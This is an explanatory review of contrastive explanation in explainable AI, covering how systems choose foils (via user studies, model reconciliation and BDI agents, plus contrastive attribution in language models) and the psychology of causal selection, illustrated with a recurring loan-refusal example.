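| Debt | 2 | 2 | Yes: 1 would have reversed it | Yes: 3 would have reversed it | No |
| Years employed | 2 | 1 | Yes: 4 would have reversed it | No: even 0 gives a score of 0 | Yes |

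Only income passes every test, so the answer is that she earns 30,000 euros now and earned 50,000 then. This agrees with the informal answer, but partly by luck. Suppose she had earned 49,000 euros last year. Her score would have been 0.16, and without her one year of employment it would have been −0.04. That year would then count as a cause of the approval, and years employed would also pass every test. Under the definition, the bank could tell her that it refused her because she has two years of employment now and had one last year, which is absurd because the extra year raised her score. The definition covers whether a feature mattered to each outcome, but not whether the difference between the two cases raised or lowered the score. This is the problem of opposing differences that Lipton had left open.

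Miller also gave a more general definition for cases where the model itself has changed. If the bank had adopted a new formula since last year, that change could be part of the answer.

In Halpern and Pearl's theory, a cause counts as an explanation only if the explainee learns something new from it, and Miller kept this requirement. The applicant already knows that her income fell, so telling her this explains nothing unless she also learns how the bank uses income. In Miller's general version, an explanation for someone who doesn't know the model can include a statement about it. The bank could say that it requires an income of 40,000 euros from someone with her debt and employment record.

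Miller conceded that nobody can prove such definitions correct. He gave proofs that they have properties philosophers had asked for. One such property is that replacing the values in the present case with those from the other case produces the other outcome. He illustrated the definitions with small invented systems but did not test them on people, so his work doesn't show whether people who receive the resulting explanations find them helpful.

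### Does every why-question have a foil?

Miller wrote that people do not ask "Why P?" but "Why P rather than Q?", even if they often leave Q, the foil, unstated. Kareem Khalifa, a self-described "card-carrying explanatory contrastivist", points out that explaining why Jane rather than John did well in chemistry is very different from explaining why Jane did well in chemistry rather than in biology. Such examples prove that changing the foil can change the answer, but not that there is always a foil. *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (2025) says only that people "typically" understand why-questions relative to a set of alternatives.

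Weber and Van Bouwel reject the claim that all why-questions are contrastive. Some ask about plain facts, such as why John stole a bike, and they point out that most classical theories of explanation were about these. Others are comparative, such as why both John and Peter stole something. If the bank refused both the applicant and her neighbour, she might ask what they had in common, and a rule for finding differences would not help answer that.

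Temple argued that "Why P rather than Q?" just means "Why P and not Q?", an ordinary question about a longer fact. Lipton answered that explaining "P and not Q" requires explaining both why P happened and why Q didn't, whereas a contrastive answer needs only a difference between them. The philosopher Wesley Salmon raised a different objection, based on chance events. Suppose someone draws a green ball at random from an urn of mostly red ones. In his view, the contents of the urn and the random draw explain the result, even though they don't make green more likely than red.

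Defenders can reply that a plain question has an implicit foil, which is that P did not happen. This keeps the universal claim true but makes it trivial, because every statement has a negation. A more useful claim is that many questions have a more specific foil and that the answer depends on it. An auditor who asks the bank for a full account of how it reached a decision may have no such foil in mind, and then the formula with all its inputs is a better answer than any single difference.

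### Are contrastive questions easier to answer?

Lipton thinks so because an explainer can leave out every cause that fact and foil share, and doesn't even have to know them. In Miller's example, someone who knows only that a creature has four wings can explain why a program classified it as a bee rather than a fly, since flies have two. A full explanation of "bee" would also need the legs, the eyes and the sting. The shorter explanation may also be more useful. Lipton imagined a car that belches black smoke. A complete list of causes would include many that the engine needs to run, and an owner who removed one of those might break the engine. An explanation of why the car smokes rather than running normally is much more likely to point to the fault.

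Some psychological evidence suggests that contrasts influence how people reason. Seth Chin-Parker and Julie Cantelon (2017) ran experiments on how people learn categories by explaining, and concluded that contrasts guide what they learn. This supports the view that foils direct explanation, but learning categories in a laboratory differs greatly from understanding a decision about one's own loan, and the experiments do not establish that contrastive answers are easier to follow. Evidence on such effects is also fairly thin. *The surprising consequences of engaging in contrastive explanation*, a study of 340 adults, notes that researchers have widely appreciated that explanation is contrastive, but not the cognitive consequences of this.

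A contrast shortens an explanation only if the foil is specific. Lipton argued that answering "Why P rather than not-P?" still requires the full list of causes. To explain why a barn burned down rather than not burning down, one would have to mention the oxygen and the dry hay as well as the dropped cigarette, because the absence of any of them could have prevented the fire and the question doesn't single one out.

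This limits how much the theory can help the applicant. A program that sorts pictures into dozens of species has many specific foils, and asking "why a crow rather than a magpie?" excludes the beak and the feathers because both birds have them. The bank's model has only two outputs, so "granted" means "not refused", and all three features remain in the answer. To give her a shorter answer, the bank must either compare her with an actual case, such as her colleague's or her own from last year, or use another rule to choose among the causes.

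## How can a system tell which alternative the asker has in mind?

People often leave the foil unstated. The applicant will probably ask only "Why did the bank refuse my loan?", and the bank's software has to work out what she is comparing the refusal with. Suppose she is thinking of last year, when the bank approved her, but the software compares her with her colleague. It will then correctly name her debt as the reason she was refused and her colleague wasn't, but it will leave out the fall in her income since last year.

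### How people infer an unstated foil

Besch and Gerstenberg (2026), in *Why Someone Asked "Why"*, studied how people guess the foil. In the study, 200 participants read 15 short stories, each with an event such as "Sally opens the window". One group saw the question "Why did Sally open the window?" and chose which of three alternatives the questioner had in mind. Three other groups judged similar sets of alternatives without seeing the question. The first judged what could happen next, before learning of the event. The second judged which alternative was closest to what had happened, and the third judged what could have happened instead.

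Answers about what could have happened instead matched the foils people chose best, with a correlation of 0.82, compared with 0.62 for closeness and 0.58 for expectations beforehand. Hindsight matters in one story where Frank wants a cooler room and the air conditioning would cool it better than an open window. Readers may at first expect Frank to do something, but once they learn that Sally opened the window, the most obvious alternative is that she could have turned on the air conditioning.

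The participants chose from three ready-made alternatives and saw the question only in writing. In speech, people can signal which alternative they have in mind by stressing a word. "Why did *Sally* open the window?" suggests that the speaker expected someone else to do it.

Besch and Gerstenberg gave the same task to four language models and compared the foil each model chose most often with people's most common choice. The two matched in 12 of the 15 stories for Llama-3.1-70B, 10 for GPT-5.2, 6 for Mistral-7B and 5 for Qwen2.5-7B. Random guessing would match in about five. The models had to reply with a single letter, so they could not write out any reasoning, and newer models may do better. Based on these results, Besch and Gerstenberg suggest that people may need to state the foil when they ask a chatbot why-questions.

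### Asking the user, or choosing a standard foil

The most direct solution is to ask the user. The bank's website could ask the applicant whether she is thinking of an earlier decision, another applicant or something else. This adds a step for her, and she may not know which comparisons the software can handle. In a system that recommends decisions, the user can reveal the foil by answering first, but earlier studies cited in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2025) found that people tend to dislike getting advice after they have decided.

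Many XAI methods use the model's second-highest-scoring answer as the foil instead of finding out which alternative the user has in mind. If a program classifies a bird as a crow and gives "magpie" the next-highest score, it explains why it classified the bird as a crow rather than a magpie. This takes little extra computation because the model has already computed the scores, but the user may have expected a pigeon. The method doesn't help the loan applicant either, because the bank's model has only one other output.

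A system can also compare the outcome with what is normal. In medicine, the foil could be the treatment that official guidelines recommend. Buçinca and colleagues cite a study in which clinicians said they would prefer explanations that compared an AI system's suggestion with the standard of care. But the asker may have a different standard in mind, as the loan applicant does when the bank's list of attributions compares her with a typical applicant.

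### Predicting the user's own answer

Buçinca and colleagues instead tried to predict what a person would have chosen without help. Their participants picked the best of seven forms of exercise for fictional characters. One character, Natalie, was a retired 62-year-old woman who wanted to build muscle and become more flexible. The AI system suggested pilates, and participants read that many people would choose resistance training. The explanation was that resistance training might build more muscle, but pilates would do more for her flexibility. A one-sided explanation listed the advantages of pilates without comparing it with anything.

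To predict the foils, the researchers trained a model on 100 unaided choices they had collected from 20 people. For each character, the foil was the choice this model rated most likely, other than the AI's suggestion. The researchers also simulated the AI system to control its mistakes, and the simulated AI was right on 10 of 14 tasks.

The researchers recruited 800 people and kept 628 after removing careless or confused responses. Each participant did five tasks alone, 14 with whatever help their group received, and five more alone. Two groups received contrastive explanations before deciding, one with predicted foils and the other with foils picked at random. A third group answered first, and the explanation then used each participant's own answer as the foil. Of the other two groups, one received one-sided explanations and the other received no AI help. The table shows the share of correct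 answers in the last five tasks, adjusted for how well people did in the first five. It also shows how often they followed the AI when it was wrong.

| Group | Correct afterwards, without AI | Followed wrong AI advice |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 32% | – |
| One-sided explanation | 39% | 58% |
| Contrastive, random foil | 41% | 54% |
| Contrastive, own answer as foil | 43% | 59% |
| Contrastive, predicted foil | 47% | 58% |

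People who had seen predicted foils did significantly better afterwards than those who had seen one-sided explanations. While the AI was helping, accuracy was about the same with one-sided explanations (58%), predicted foils (56%) and the participants' own answers as foils (57%). None of the contrastive explanations made people noticeably better at rejecting bad advice. When the AI's advice was bad, the foil was an even worse choice, so comparing the two could mislead people.

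The evidence that predicting the foil helped is weaker. The six-point advantage of predicted over random foils was only marginally significant (p = 0.09). Buçinca and colleagues point out that even a random exercise usually met some of the character's needs, so the random foils may have been too sensible for a fair test. People who saw their own answers compared with the AI's should have learned the most if only the foil's accuracy mattered, but they did not score significantly higher than people who saw one-sided explanations. However, they also saw fewer contrasts, because they got a one-sided explanation whenever their answer agreed with the AI's.

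Participants who had to answer first also felt less competent and less connected to the AI than the other groups that had AI help. A predicted foil avoids this problem, but it requires data on what people choose. It also treats everyone alike unless the system has a separate model of each user.

No group received the model's second choice as a foil, so the experiment can't show that predicted foils are better than this simpler option. In a separate comparison, the two methods picked the same foil about 63% of the time. Buçinca and colleagues expect contrastive explanations to help most when there are many options.

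### Comparing the system's model with the user's

A system can also try to find the mistaken belief behind the user's expectation. Sarath Sreedharan, Tathagata Chakraborti, Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues developed this approach, called model reconciliation, for planning programs, which search for the best sequence of actions to reach a goal. A user with a different idea of what a robot can do may expect a different plan. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) defines an explanation as an update to the user's model of the robot that makes the robot's best plan also the best under that model.

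*Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (2017) gives the example of a robot that has to tuck in its hand before it moves. A user who doesn't know this sees a wasted step, so the system explains that moving requires a tucked hand. Once the user accepts this, the robot's plan looks at least as good as any alternative, so the system doesn't need to know which one the user had in mind.

The same idea works for the loan. Suppose the applicant wrongly believes that the bank uses a weight of −0.2 for debt instead of −0.5, and 0.1 for years employed instead of 0.2. She would calculate her score as 1.2 − 0.4 + 0.2 − 1.0 = 0, just enough for approval. If the bank corrects only the weight for employment, her estimate rises to 0.2 and the refusal still puzzles her. If it corrects only the weight for debt, her estimate falls to −0.6 and she can see why the bank refused.

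*Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (2018), an empirical study with the same main title, calls the smallest set of updates that is enough a minimally complete explanation. In this case, that is the correction to the weight for debt. The explanation is short because it leaves her other mistake uncorrected, so she would still have the wrong score. An auditor would want both corrections.

The main difficulty is finding out what the user believes. The bank has no record of how the applicant thinks its formula works. If it guesses wrong, it may correct a mistake she never made and miss the one she did make.

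### Covering every possible foil

If a system can't tell which alternative the user has in mind, it can include the reasons relevant to any of them. Winikoff (2026) developed an algorithm for this in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*. A BDI agent is a program built on explicit beliefs, desires (goals) and intentions (adopted plans). Its possible behaviour forms a tree, with a main goal at the top that branches into smaller goals and finally into single actions. At some branching points the agent must carry out every branch, and at others it chooses one.

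In Winikoff's example, an agent that wants coffee can use the kitchen, which requires a staff card, use the coffee machine in the office of a colleague, Ann, or buy coffee at a shop. The agent fetches its own card and goes to the kitchen. A colleague's card is also available and the agent has money, but Ann is not in her office. If someone asks why the agent fetched its own card, the full answer contains six factors.

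To answer a contrastive question, the algorithm finds the point in the tree where the branches leading to the fact and the foil split. It removes goals and conditions above the split, because they apply to both. It also removes the preconditions of earlier actions, assuming the user would have asked about those actions if they had been surprising. This leaves the reasons for the choice at the split and for any later choices on the way to the fact. Winikoff works out the table's column for a colleague's card, and the column for the shop follows from his definitions.

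| Factor in the full answer | Why not a colleague's card? | Why not go to the shop? |
|---|---|---|
| The agent wanted kitchen coffee | Removed | Kept |
| It had its own card | Kept | Kept |
| A staff card was available | Removed | Kept |
| Ann was not in her office | Removed | Kept |
| It preferred its own card to a colleague's | Kept | Kept |
| It preferred kitchen coffee to shop coffee | Removed | Kept |

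When the foil is a colleague's card, two factors remain: the agent had its own card and preferred to use it. When the foil is the shop, the algorithm removes nothing, not even Ann's absence, which has no bearing on the choice between the kitchen and the shop.

When the user names no foil, the algorithm finds all the valid ones. A valid foil is an action the agent did not take but could have taken to start a different branch at some point of choice. Here the valid foils are borrowing a colleague's card, going to Ann's office and going to the shop. The algorithm builds an answer for each foil and combines them, so the final answer includes every factor that appears in at least one. Since the answer about the shop has all six factors, the combined answer is no shorter than the full one. In other cases this method shortens the answer somewhat, because it drops goals that all the alternatives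 share.

Winikoff compared the lengths of contrastive and full explanations on 1,000 randomly generated trees. Once full explanations had more than ten factors, the typical contrastive explanation stayed about the same length however long the full one became. But he measured this separately for each named foil, not for the combined answers, so users who leave the foil unstated should expect a smaller reduction in length.

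*Contrastive Explanations for Argumentation-Based Conclusions* (2021) presents a similar method for programs that weigh arguments against one another. When a question names no foil, the method works one out from the structure of the arguments. Under its definition, an argument without a foil is one that no other argument attacks.

### Winikoff's experiment with a robot and a drone

Shorter answers are not necessarily better, so Winikoff also tested them on people. Participants read about a robot that makes pancakes and a drone that helps with search and rescue, with three scenarios for each. One group read full explanations, one read contrastive explanations, and one read none. Winikoff analysed 104 of the 161 responses, after removing 30 people who failed attention checks and 27 who answered questions about trust inconsistently.

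Contrastive explanations produced significantly more trust than full ones for both systems. On a five-point scale, the median for contrastive explanations was 3.5 for the robot and 3.67 for the drone. The medians for full explanations were 3.0 and 3.17, but Winikoff gives 3.0 for the robot and 3.17 for the drone in one passage and the reverse in another. Both numbers are below the medians for contrastive explanations, so the inconsistency doesn't affect the main result.

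Both are also below the medians for no explanation, which were 3.33 for the robot and 3.5 for the drone. Trust did not differ significantly between either kind of explanation and no explanation. In two scenarios, people given full explanations were significantly less confident that the system had acted correctly than people given none. Winikoff suggests that overly long or complex explanations may reduce trust.

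In two of the drone scenarios, the drone was delivering supplies, but the full explanation mentioned a task to guide a responder. The contrastive explanations did not mention that task. Some of the drone's lower trust scores may therefore come from this mismatch rather than from the length of the explanations.

At the end, all participants compared the two kinds of explanation for each scenario. They preferred the contrastive one in the first two scenarios and the full one in the next two, and had no clear preference in the last two. In the third scenario, the robot uses a spatula to flip a pancake that is ready on one side. The contrastive explanation was "I did this because I have a spatula", and the full one also mentioned that the first side was ready.

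The algorithm's foil was flipping the pancake by throwing it, but the explanation didn't mention throwing, so participants could not have known what it was comparing. Someone might have wondered instead why the robot flipped the pancake at that moment rather than waiting, and mentioning the spatula would not have answered that question. Winikoff offers this mismatch as a plausible reason for the preference, though he did not ask participants which foil they had in mind.

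The fourth scenario may have the same problem, even though its explanation stated the foil. The drone has agreed to guide a responder but flies to a charging station because its battery is low. The contrastive explanation says that the drone flew there "instead of charging the battery" because it was not at the station. A more natural question is why it didn't go to the responder. The answer is the low battery, which only the full explanation mentioned. Winikoff recommends making sure that the foil matches what the user expects, for example by having the user state it.

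### Choosing a foil for a language model

Language models have far more possible outputs than a bank or a coffee-fetching agent. Some early work used tasks with only a few answers, where the foil is another label. In an example from *Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MiCE)* (2020), a model must predict from a letter how Ann will travel. Its answer is "by train". If the foil is "on foot", a good explanation is that the writer plans to meet her at the train station.

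In 2021, Alon Jacovi and colleagues studied models that sort texts into classes. They erased a feature of the text and kept only the part of the model's internal representation that separates the fact from the foil. They measured how much the erasure changed the probabilities of these two classes.

*Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* (Yin and Neubig, 2022) extended this approach to language models, which choose the next word from tens of thousands of possibilities. Given "Can you stop the dog from", GPT-2 predicts "barking". Standard attribution methods usually give the most credit to the last word, "from", which explains why a verb ending in "-ing" comes next but not why the verb is "barking". The contrastive method credits "dog" when the foil is "crying" and "stop" when the foil is "walking".

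One of their methods removes each input word in turn, measures how much the predicted word's score falls, and subtracts the fall in the foil's score. Suppose the predicted word is "barking" and the foil is "crying". If removing "from" lowers both scores by 3, the difference is 0, so "from" gets no credit. If removing "dog" lowers the score of "barking" by 2 and that of "crying" by 0.5, "dog" gets 1.5. Evidence that supports both words equally cancels out, as Lipton's difference condition would require.

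Yin and Neubig asked ten graduate students in machine learning to guess which of two words GPT-2 had predicted. Without an explanation, the students were right 61.4% of the time. With one attribution method, their accuracy rose to 64.0% for ordinary explanations and 65.6% for contrastive ones. With the method of removing words, it rose to 63.1% and 64.6%. Yin and Neubig report the advantage of contrastive explanations as significant, but it is only about 1.5 percentage points. They also supplied the foil, so the experiment did not test whether anyone could guess it.

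Later work changed how the credit is calculated but still needed a foil. *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (2023) divides the difference between the two words' scores among the input words. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar method to mistakes that small language models made on standard tests of mathematics, coding, following instructions and acting as agents. It compares the first wrong token (a word or part of a word) in each answer with a token that would have led to a correct answer.

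A suitable pair existed for 41% of the failures in mathematics but only 17% to 21% in the other three tests. The strict criteria required that substituting the alternative token lead to a correct answer and that the model had clearly preferred the wrong one. Tan and colleagues note that some mistakes have several plausible starting points and others have none.

Someone who asks a chatbot why it recommended one treatment rather than another is comparing two whole recommendations, which may differ in many words. An explanation that uses a single token as the foil, even a suitable one, covers only the model's preference at one point in the text, which may not be what the user was asking about.

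## Why do people name one or two causes and leave out the rest?

Knowing the foil narrows an explanation, but it may still leave too many causes. If the applicant asks why the bank refused her loan rather than granting it, her income, debt and years of employment are all still relevant. Someone explaining the refusal to a friend would probably mention only one or two of them. Psychologists call this choice "causal selection".

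The psychologist Denis Hilton argued that people select causes because causal chains are too large to comprehend. According to Miller, Hilton drew up the chain for a story of only a few paragraphs about a fatal car accident, and it had over 20 events and 30 causes.

People can leave out a cause without denying that it was one. Those who say that lightning started a forest fire know that the fire also needed oxygen. Quillien and Lucas (2023), in *Counterfactuals and the Logic of Causal Selection*, point out that someone could know all the facts about the fire and still have no sense that the lightning was more of a cause than the oxygen. People must therefore use some further criterion to choose among causes, and experiments have identified several.

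### Abnormal, controllable and recent events

Hilton and Slugoski proposed in 1986 that people select abnormal causes, judged against the background knowledge they share with the person receiving the explanation. A cause is more abnormal the further it departs from what is usual or from what a norm requires. Faulty seals explain the Challenger space shuttle's explosion better than oxygen in the atmosphere does, because oxygen is present at every launch and most shuttles do not have faulty seals.

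Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky had studied the related question of what people change when they imagine that an event had not happened. Their participants read about Mr Jones, who died when a truck hit his car. In one version, he had taken an unusual route home to enjoy the view, and in the other, he had taken his normal route but left early. Participants imagined being his relatives and completed a sentence beginning "if only". Those who had read about the unusual route were more likely than the others to change the route, and those who had read about the early departure were more likely to change the time. When participants instead imagined being relatives of the truck's teenage driver, who had taken drugs, they more often changed something he had done.

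Girotto and colleagues found that control can matter more than abnormality. In their story, Mr Bianchi gets home late and finds his wife unconscious, and she dies. He was late because he had stopped at a bar and because of three events outside his control, such as abnormal traffic. When participants imagined how things could have gone differently, they overwhelmingly changed the stop at the bar, wherever it came in the sequence and whether or not it was normal for him. They were less inclined to change a stop that an asthma attack had forced on him. McCloy and Byrne later used a similar story with several voluntary stops, and participants were more likely to name inappropriate stops, such as one to buy a burger, as causes.

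Hilton and colleagues tested how intention affects people's judgments of explanations, using an accident on an icy road. The water on the road came from someone who sprayed it deliberately, someone who put it there by accident, or a storm. Participants rated the deliberate act as the best explanation and the storm as the worst.

The evidence for recency is weaker. Dale Miller and Gunasegaram asked participants to choose exam questions as if they were teachers. Participants chose easier questions if they believed that the students had already studied. This fits the idea that people more readily imagine the latest event going differently, and that a teacher who chooses the questions last therefore expects more of the blame. But the participants weren't explaining anything. In the study by Hilton and colleagues, people had little preference for the later of two events of the same kind.

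The "if only" experiments are also indirect evidence about explanation. Quillien and Lucas note that the events people most easily imagine happening differently are not always the ones they judge the most important causes.

### Broken rules

A well-known series of experiments began with a story by Knobe and Fraser (2008) about a receptionist's pens. Administrative assistants are allowed to take the pens, but professors are supposed to buy their own. In practice, both groups take them. One morning an assistant and Professor Smith each take a pen, and later the receptionist has none left when she needs to write down an important message. Both people contributed equally to the shortage, but participants tended to say that the professor had caused the problem.

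Halpern and Hitchcock's *Graded Causation and Defaults* (2013) reports a repeat of the experiment in which the average ratings were 4.05 for the professor and 2.51 for the assistant. The gap was smaller than in the original but still statistically significant.

*Normality and actual causal strength* (Icard, Kominsky and Knobe, 2017) describes several variations on the pen experiment. Participants were less inclined to name the professor as a cause when the rules let professors take pens too. Both groups usually took pens in both versions, so the difference came from the rule and not from how common the behaviour was. In another version, participants still tended to name the professor even though professors always took pens and assistants, the only ones allowed to, never did. In a study on abortion and euthanasia, people with opposing moral views also made opposing judgements about what someone's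 actions had caused.

*Actual causation and the art of modeling* (2011) adds legal standards to the norms that can affect which causes people name. For example, people could judge a seat belt to be a cause of a traffic death if it falls short of the legal standard for strength.

Researchers disagree about why norms have this effect. Some think that people who say "caused" are partly assigning blame. Icard and colleagues think instead that norms influence which alternatives people imagine.

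### A measure of causal strength

Icard and colleagues suggest that people judge a cause C by imagining the situation many times, sometimes with C and sometimes without it. When they imagine it without C, they keep everything else as it was and check whether the outcome still happens. If it does not, C was necessary. When they imagine it with C, they let the other circumstances vary and check whether the outcome happens anyway. If it does, C was sufficient. The strength of C is the share of these checks that it passes:

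strength of C = (1 − P(C)) × necessity + P(C) × sufficiency

P(C) is how often people imagine C as present. Icard and colleagues assume that people do this more often the more normal C is, whether because C is common or because it follows a rule. In the simplest case, P(C) equals C's probability.

Suppose an outcome has two causes, A with a probability of 0.1 and B with a probability of 0.9, and both have occurred. The table shows the strength of each cause when the outcome needs both and when either is enough.

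| The outcome needs | Cause | Necessity | Sufficiency | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both A and B | A | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.99 |
| Both A and B | B | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19 |
| Either A or B | A | 0 | 1 | 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.10 |
| Either A or B | B | 0 | 1 | 0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.90 |

When an outcome needs two causes, people judge the unusual one to be much stronger. When either would have been enough, they judge the more usual one to be stronger. People mostly imagine an unusual cause as absent, so they mostly check whether it was necessary. The unusual cause was necessary if the outcome needed both, but not if the other alone would have been enough.

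The measure also implies that a cause can seem weaker because another cause is unusual. If the outcome needs both A and B, raising the probability of A from 0.1 to 0.9 raises the strength of B from 0.19 to 0.91. Kominsky and colleagues had already observed this effect in 2015, in a game that players won by getting heads on a coin and a high enough total on two dice. Participants were less inclined to say the player won because of the coin when the dice had to total more than 11 than when they had to total more than 2.

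The reversal was a new prediction, and Icard and colleagues tested it in two experiments. In one story, Billy and Suzy enter a room and set off a motion detector. Depending on the version, the detector needs two people or only one, and Billy is or isn't allowed in the room. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that Billy caused the detector to go off. The first experiment used four stories about rules, and the second used four about events that were likely or unlikely. The table gives the average ratings.

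| Experiment | Participants | Both needed: abnormal | Both needed: normal | Either enough: abnormal | Either enough: normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | 426 | 5.61 | 3.37 | 3.25 | 4.18 |
| Likelihood | 370 | 5.58 | 4.58 | 3.89 | 4.67 |

The preference reversed in both experiments, though it was weaker when either cause was enough. Blame alone can't easily explain this. Billy is more to blame when he breaks a rule, but when one person was enough to set off the detector, people rated him as less of a cause if he had broken one.

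Blame may still have some influence. When the outcome needed both causes, breaking a rule raised the ratings less in the one story that ended well. Icard and colleagues suggest that people may be reluctant to credit a wrongdoer with a good result. They did not directly test whether people imagine alternatives the way the measure assumes.

In *Statistical norm effects in causal cognition*, Kirfel and Lagnado found support for the measure, but when the causes made the outcome probable rather than certain, judgements no longer depended on how usual an action was.

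### Correlation across imagined alternatives

Quillien and Lucas agree that people imagine alternatives but think people use them differently. In their account, people judge a possible cause by how strongly it correlates with the outcome across the alternatives. The alternatives also stay close to what happened, because each fact keeps its actual value with a certain probability (0.73 fitted their data best). Otherwise, its value is drawn at random according to how likely each value was beforehand.

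For the example with A and B, this gives correlations of 0.95 for A and 0.28 for B if the outcome needs both. If either is enough, the correlations are 0.14 for A and 0.49 for B. The two theories therefore agree on which cause ranks higher in each case, so Quillien and Lucas needed more complicated examples to tell the theories apart.

In Quillien and Lucas's first experiment, 37 participants judged a game in which a player draws one ball from each of four urns and wins with at least three coloured balls. In two of the urns, one ball in ten was coloured, and in the other two, nine in ten were. The player drew four coloured balls, so no single draw was necessary for the win. In such a case, the measure of Icard and colleagues gives higher scores to the likely draws. The correlation with winning is higher for the unlikely draws, because the likely ones nearly always succeed and so seldom decide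 the game. Participants rated the unlikely draws 6.45 out of 9 on average and the likely ones 5.35, as Quillien and Lucas had predicted.

In a game with three urns, people didn't always prefer the least likely cause. The player drew one ball from each urn, with a 5%, 50% or 95% chance of getting a coloured one, and needed at least two coloured balls to win. When all three balls were coloured, participants rated the 50% draw highest as a cause of the win, at 6.52, compared with 5.52 for the 5% draw and 5.12 for the 95% draw. A player usually fails at the 5% urn and succeeds at the 95% urn, so the 50% urn tends to decide the game. When the player missed at the 95% urn and won with the other two, participants rated the 5% draw highest.

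The results do not all favour Quillien and Lucas. In their third experiment, the measure of Icard and colleagues fitted the average ratings better, with a correlation of 0.98 compared with 0.80, but there were only five averages to compare. The two theories fitted the individual ratings about equally well. A fourth experiment, with a pinball game, favoured the correlation account again.

*Assessing alternative models of counterfactual reasoning* (2026) tested a newer model that also specifies the mental steps involved. The newer model did as well as the leading models, but all of them failed in some respect.

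### Which cause would a person name for the refusal?

To apply abnormality to the loan, one can divide each feature's distance from the typical value by its usual spread.

| Feature | Applicant | Typical applicant | Usual spread | Distance in spreads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debt | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Years employed | 2 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Income | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0.5 |

A person who explained the refusal this way would tend to name the applicant's debt. The bank's list of attributions put years of employment first because it ignored how much each factor usually varies. Debt is also easier for the applicant to change than years of employment, so a preference for causes she can control would lead to the same answer. But if she wants to know why the bank approved her last year and not now, the answer is still her income.

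Icard and colleagues' theory also supports naming the debt. The refusal needed all three shortfalls, and when an outcome needs all of its causes, people favour the unusual one.

The preference might reverse for another applicant. Suppose he earns 10,000 euros, owes 40,000 and has five years of employment. Either his income or his debt would have been enough for a refusal, even if everything else were typical. His debt is six spreads from typical and his income only one and a half, so the theory implies that people would tend to name his low income.

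These are extrapolations, because Icard and colleagues worked out their measure only for causes that are either present or absent. They left causes that vary in amount, such as debt, to later research.

The answer also depends on what counts as normal. *Actual causation and the art of modeling* warns that a modeller who can freely choose what counts as normal can rule out any cause. If the usual spread of debt were 20,000 euros instead of 5,000, the applicant's debt would be only half a spread from the typical amount, and years of employment would rank first. A bank could therefore change the explanation by changing the group it compares her with, without changing its formula.

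### Simple explanations and probable ones

People also prefer explanations with fewer causes. Read and Marcus-Newhall told participants about Cheryl, who had gained weight and felt tired and nauseous. She might have stopped exercising, caught mononucleosis and picked up a stomach virus, or she might be pregnant. Participants preferred the pregnancy explanation, which accounted for all three symptoms.

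The psychologist Tania Lombrozo pointed out that people might choose pregnancy because it is more probable, rather than because it is simpler. If all four conditions are about equally common, having three of them at once is much less likely than having one.

In experiments published in 2007, she described a patient whose symptoms could come from one disease or from several, and in some versions she told participants how common each disease was. Suppose one person in 1,000 has a disease that explains all the symptoms, while two other diseases that together explain them each affect one person in 20. If those two occur independently, one person in 400 has both, so the two-disease explanation is two and a half times as likely as the single-disease one.

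Participants chose the simple explanation when they were not told how common the diseases were. When they were told, the preference was weaker, but they still tended to choose the simple explanation even when the complex one was more likely. Miller reports that the complex explanation had to be significantly more likely before people chose it, but he does not give a ratio. The preference weakened further when Lombrozo told participants how likely the diseases were to occur together, instead of how likely each one was. Part of the preference may therefore come from difficulty in combining probabilities.

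People do not always prefer a single cause. Leddo and colleagues asked participants why Fred had gone to a restaurant, and they rated "Fred was hungry and had money in his pocket" as more likely than "Fred was hungry" alone, although two things together can never be more probable than one of them. In later studies, McClure and Hilton and their colleagues found the same tendency in judgements of probability, but participants usually still chose the goal alone as the best explanation. The exception was when a precondition, such as having money, was unlikely to be met, in which case it makes sense to mention it.

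### Causes and probabilities

Part of Miller's claim that "probabilities probably don't matter" in explanation is that statistics alone are unsatisfying as an explanation. If a student asks why she got only 50% in an exam, it doesn't help to tell her that most students scored around 50%. Explaining why most of them scored so low would be better, and explaining her own mark would be best. Similarly, telling the loan applicant that the bank refuses most people with her profile doesn't explain what about the profile leads to a refusal.

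A statistic can still be a good answer when it describes a cause. Miller takes an example from Josephson and Josephson, who imagine a bag containing only red balls. "All the balls in the bag are red" is a poor answer to why a particular ball is red, and "someone painted it" is better. But the statistic is a good answer to why a red ball came out of the bag, because the contents of the bag determined what could come out.

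The other part of the claim is that the likeliest explanation isn't always the best. Oxygen was certainly present around the Challenger, whereas the faulty seals were only a likely cause. The seals are still the better explanation, because the explainer can assume everyone already knows about the oxygen. McClure found in experiments that people judge explanations more by usefulness and relevance than by probability. This is stronger evidence than Miller offers for the first part, which rests mainly on examples like the exam.

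Miller writes that truth and likelihood are important but not enough to make an explanation good. People can also take probabilities into account when they select a cause. Abnormality often depends on how rare something is, and participants in the urn experiments changed their ratings when the chances changed. Miller's claim concerns only answers to why-questions, so a doctor who asks how certain a system is about a diagnosis still needs a probability.

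### What the hearer gains

Naming only a few causes makes an explanation shorter, and it may also help the hearer to act. Quillien and Lucas cite the view that people select causes that would lead to the same outcome in many similar situations, which makes it easier to predict and influence what happens next. This may also be why people focus on events that someone could have controlled. Byrne (2016) reviews research on counterfactual thinking and writes that imagining alternatives helps people explain the past and prepare for the future.

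*A Communication-First Account of Explanation* develops this idea for a listener who will manipulate the causes himself. It argues that, to help him, a speaker should name the unusual cause if the outcome needs both causes, and the usual one if either is enough. People follow this pattern in experiments.

In the example with A and B, if the outcome needs both, bringing about A makes a difference whenever B is present, which is 90% of the time, while bringing about B makes a difference only 10% of the time. If either is enough, bringing about A makes a difference only when B is absent, which is 10% of the time, while bringing about B makes a difference 90% of the time. In both cases, the speaker names the cause that makes a difference more often.

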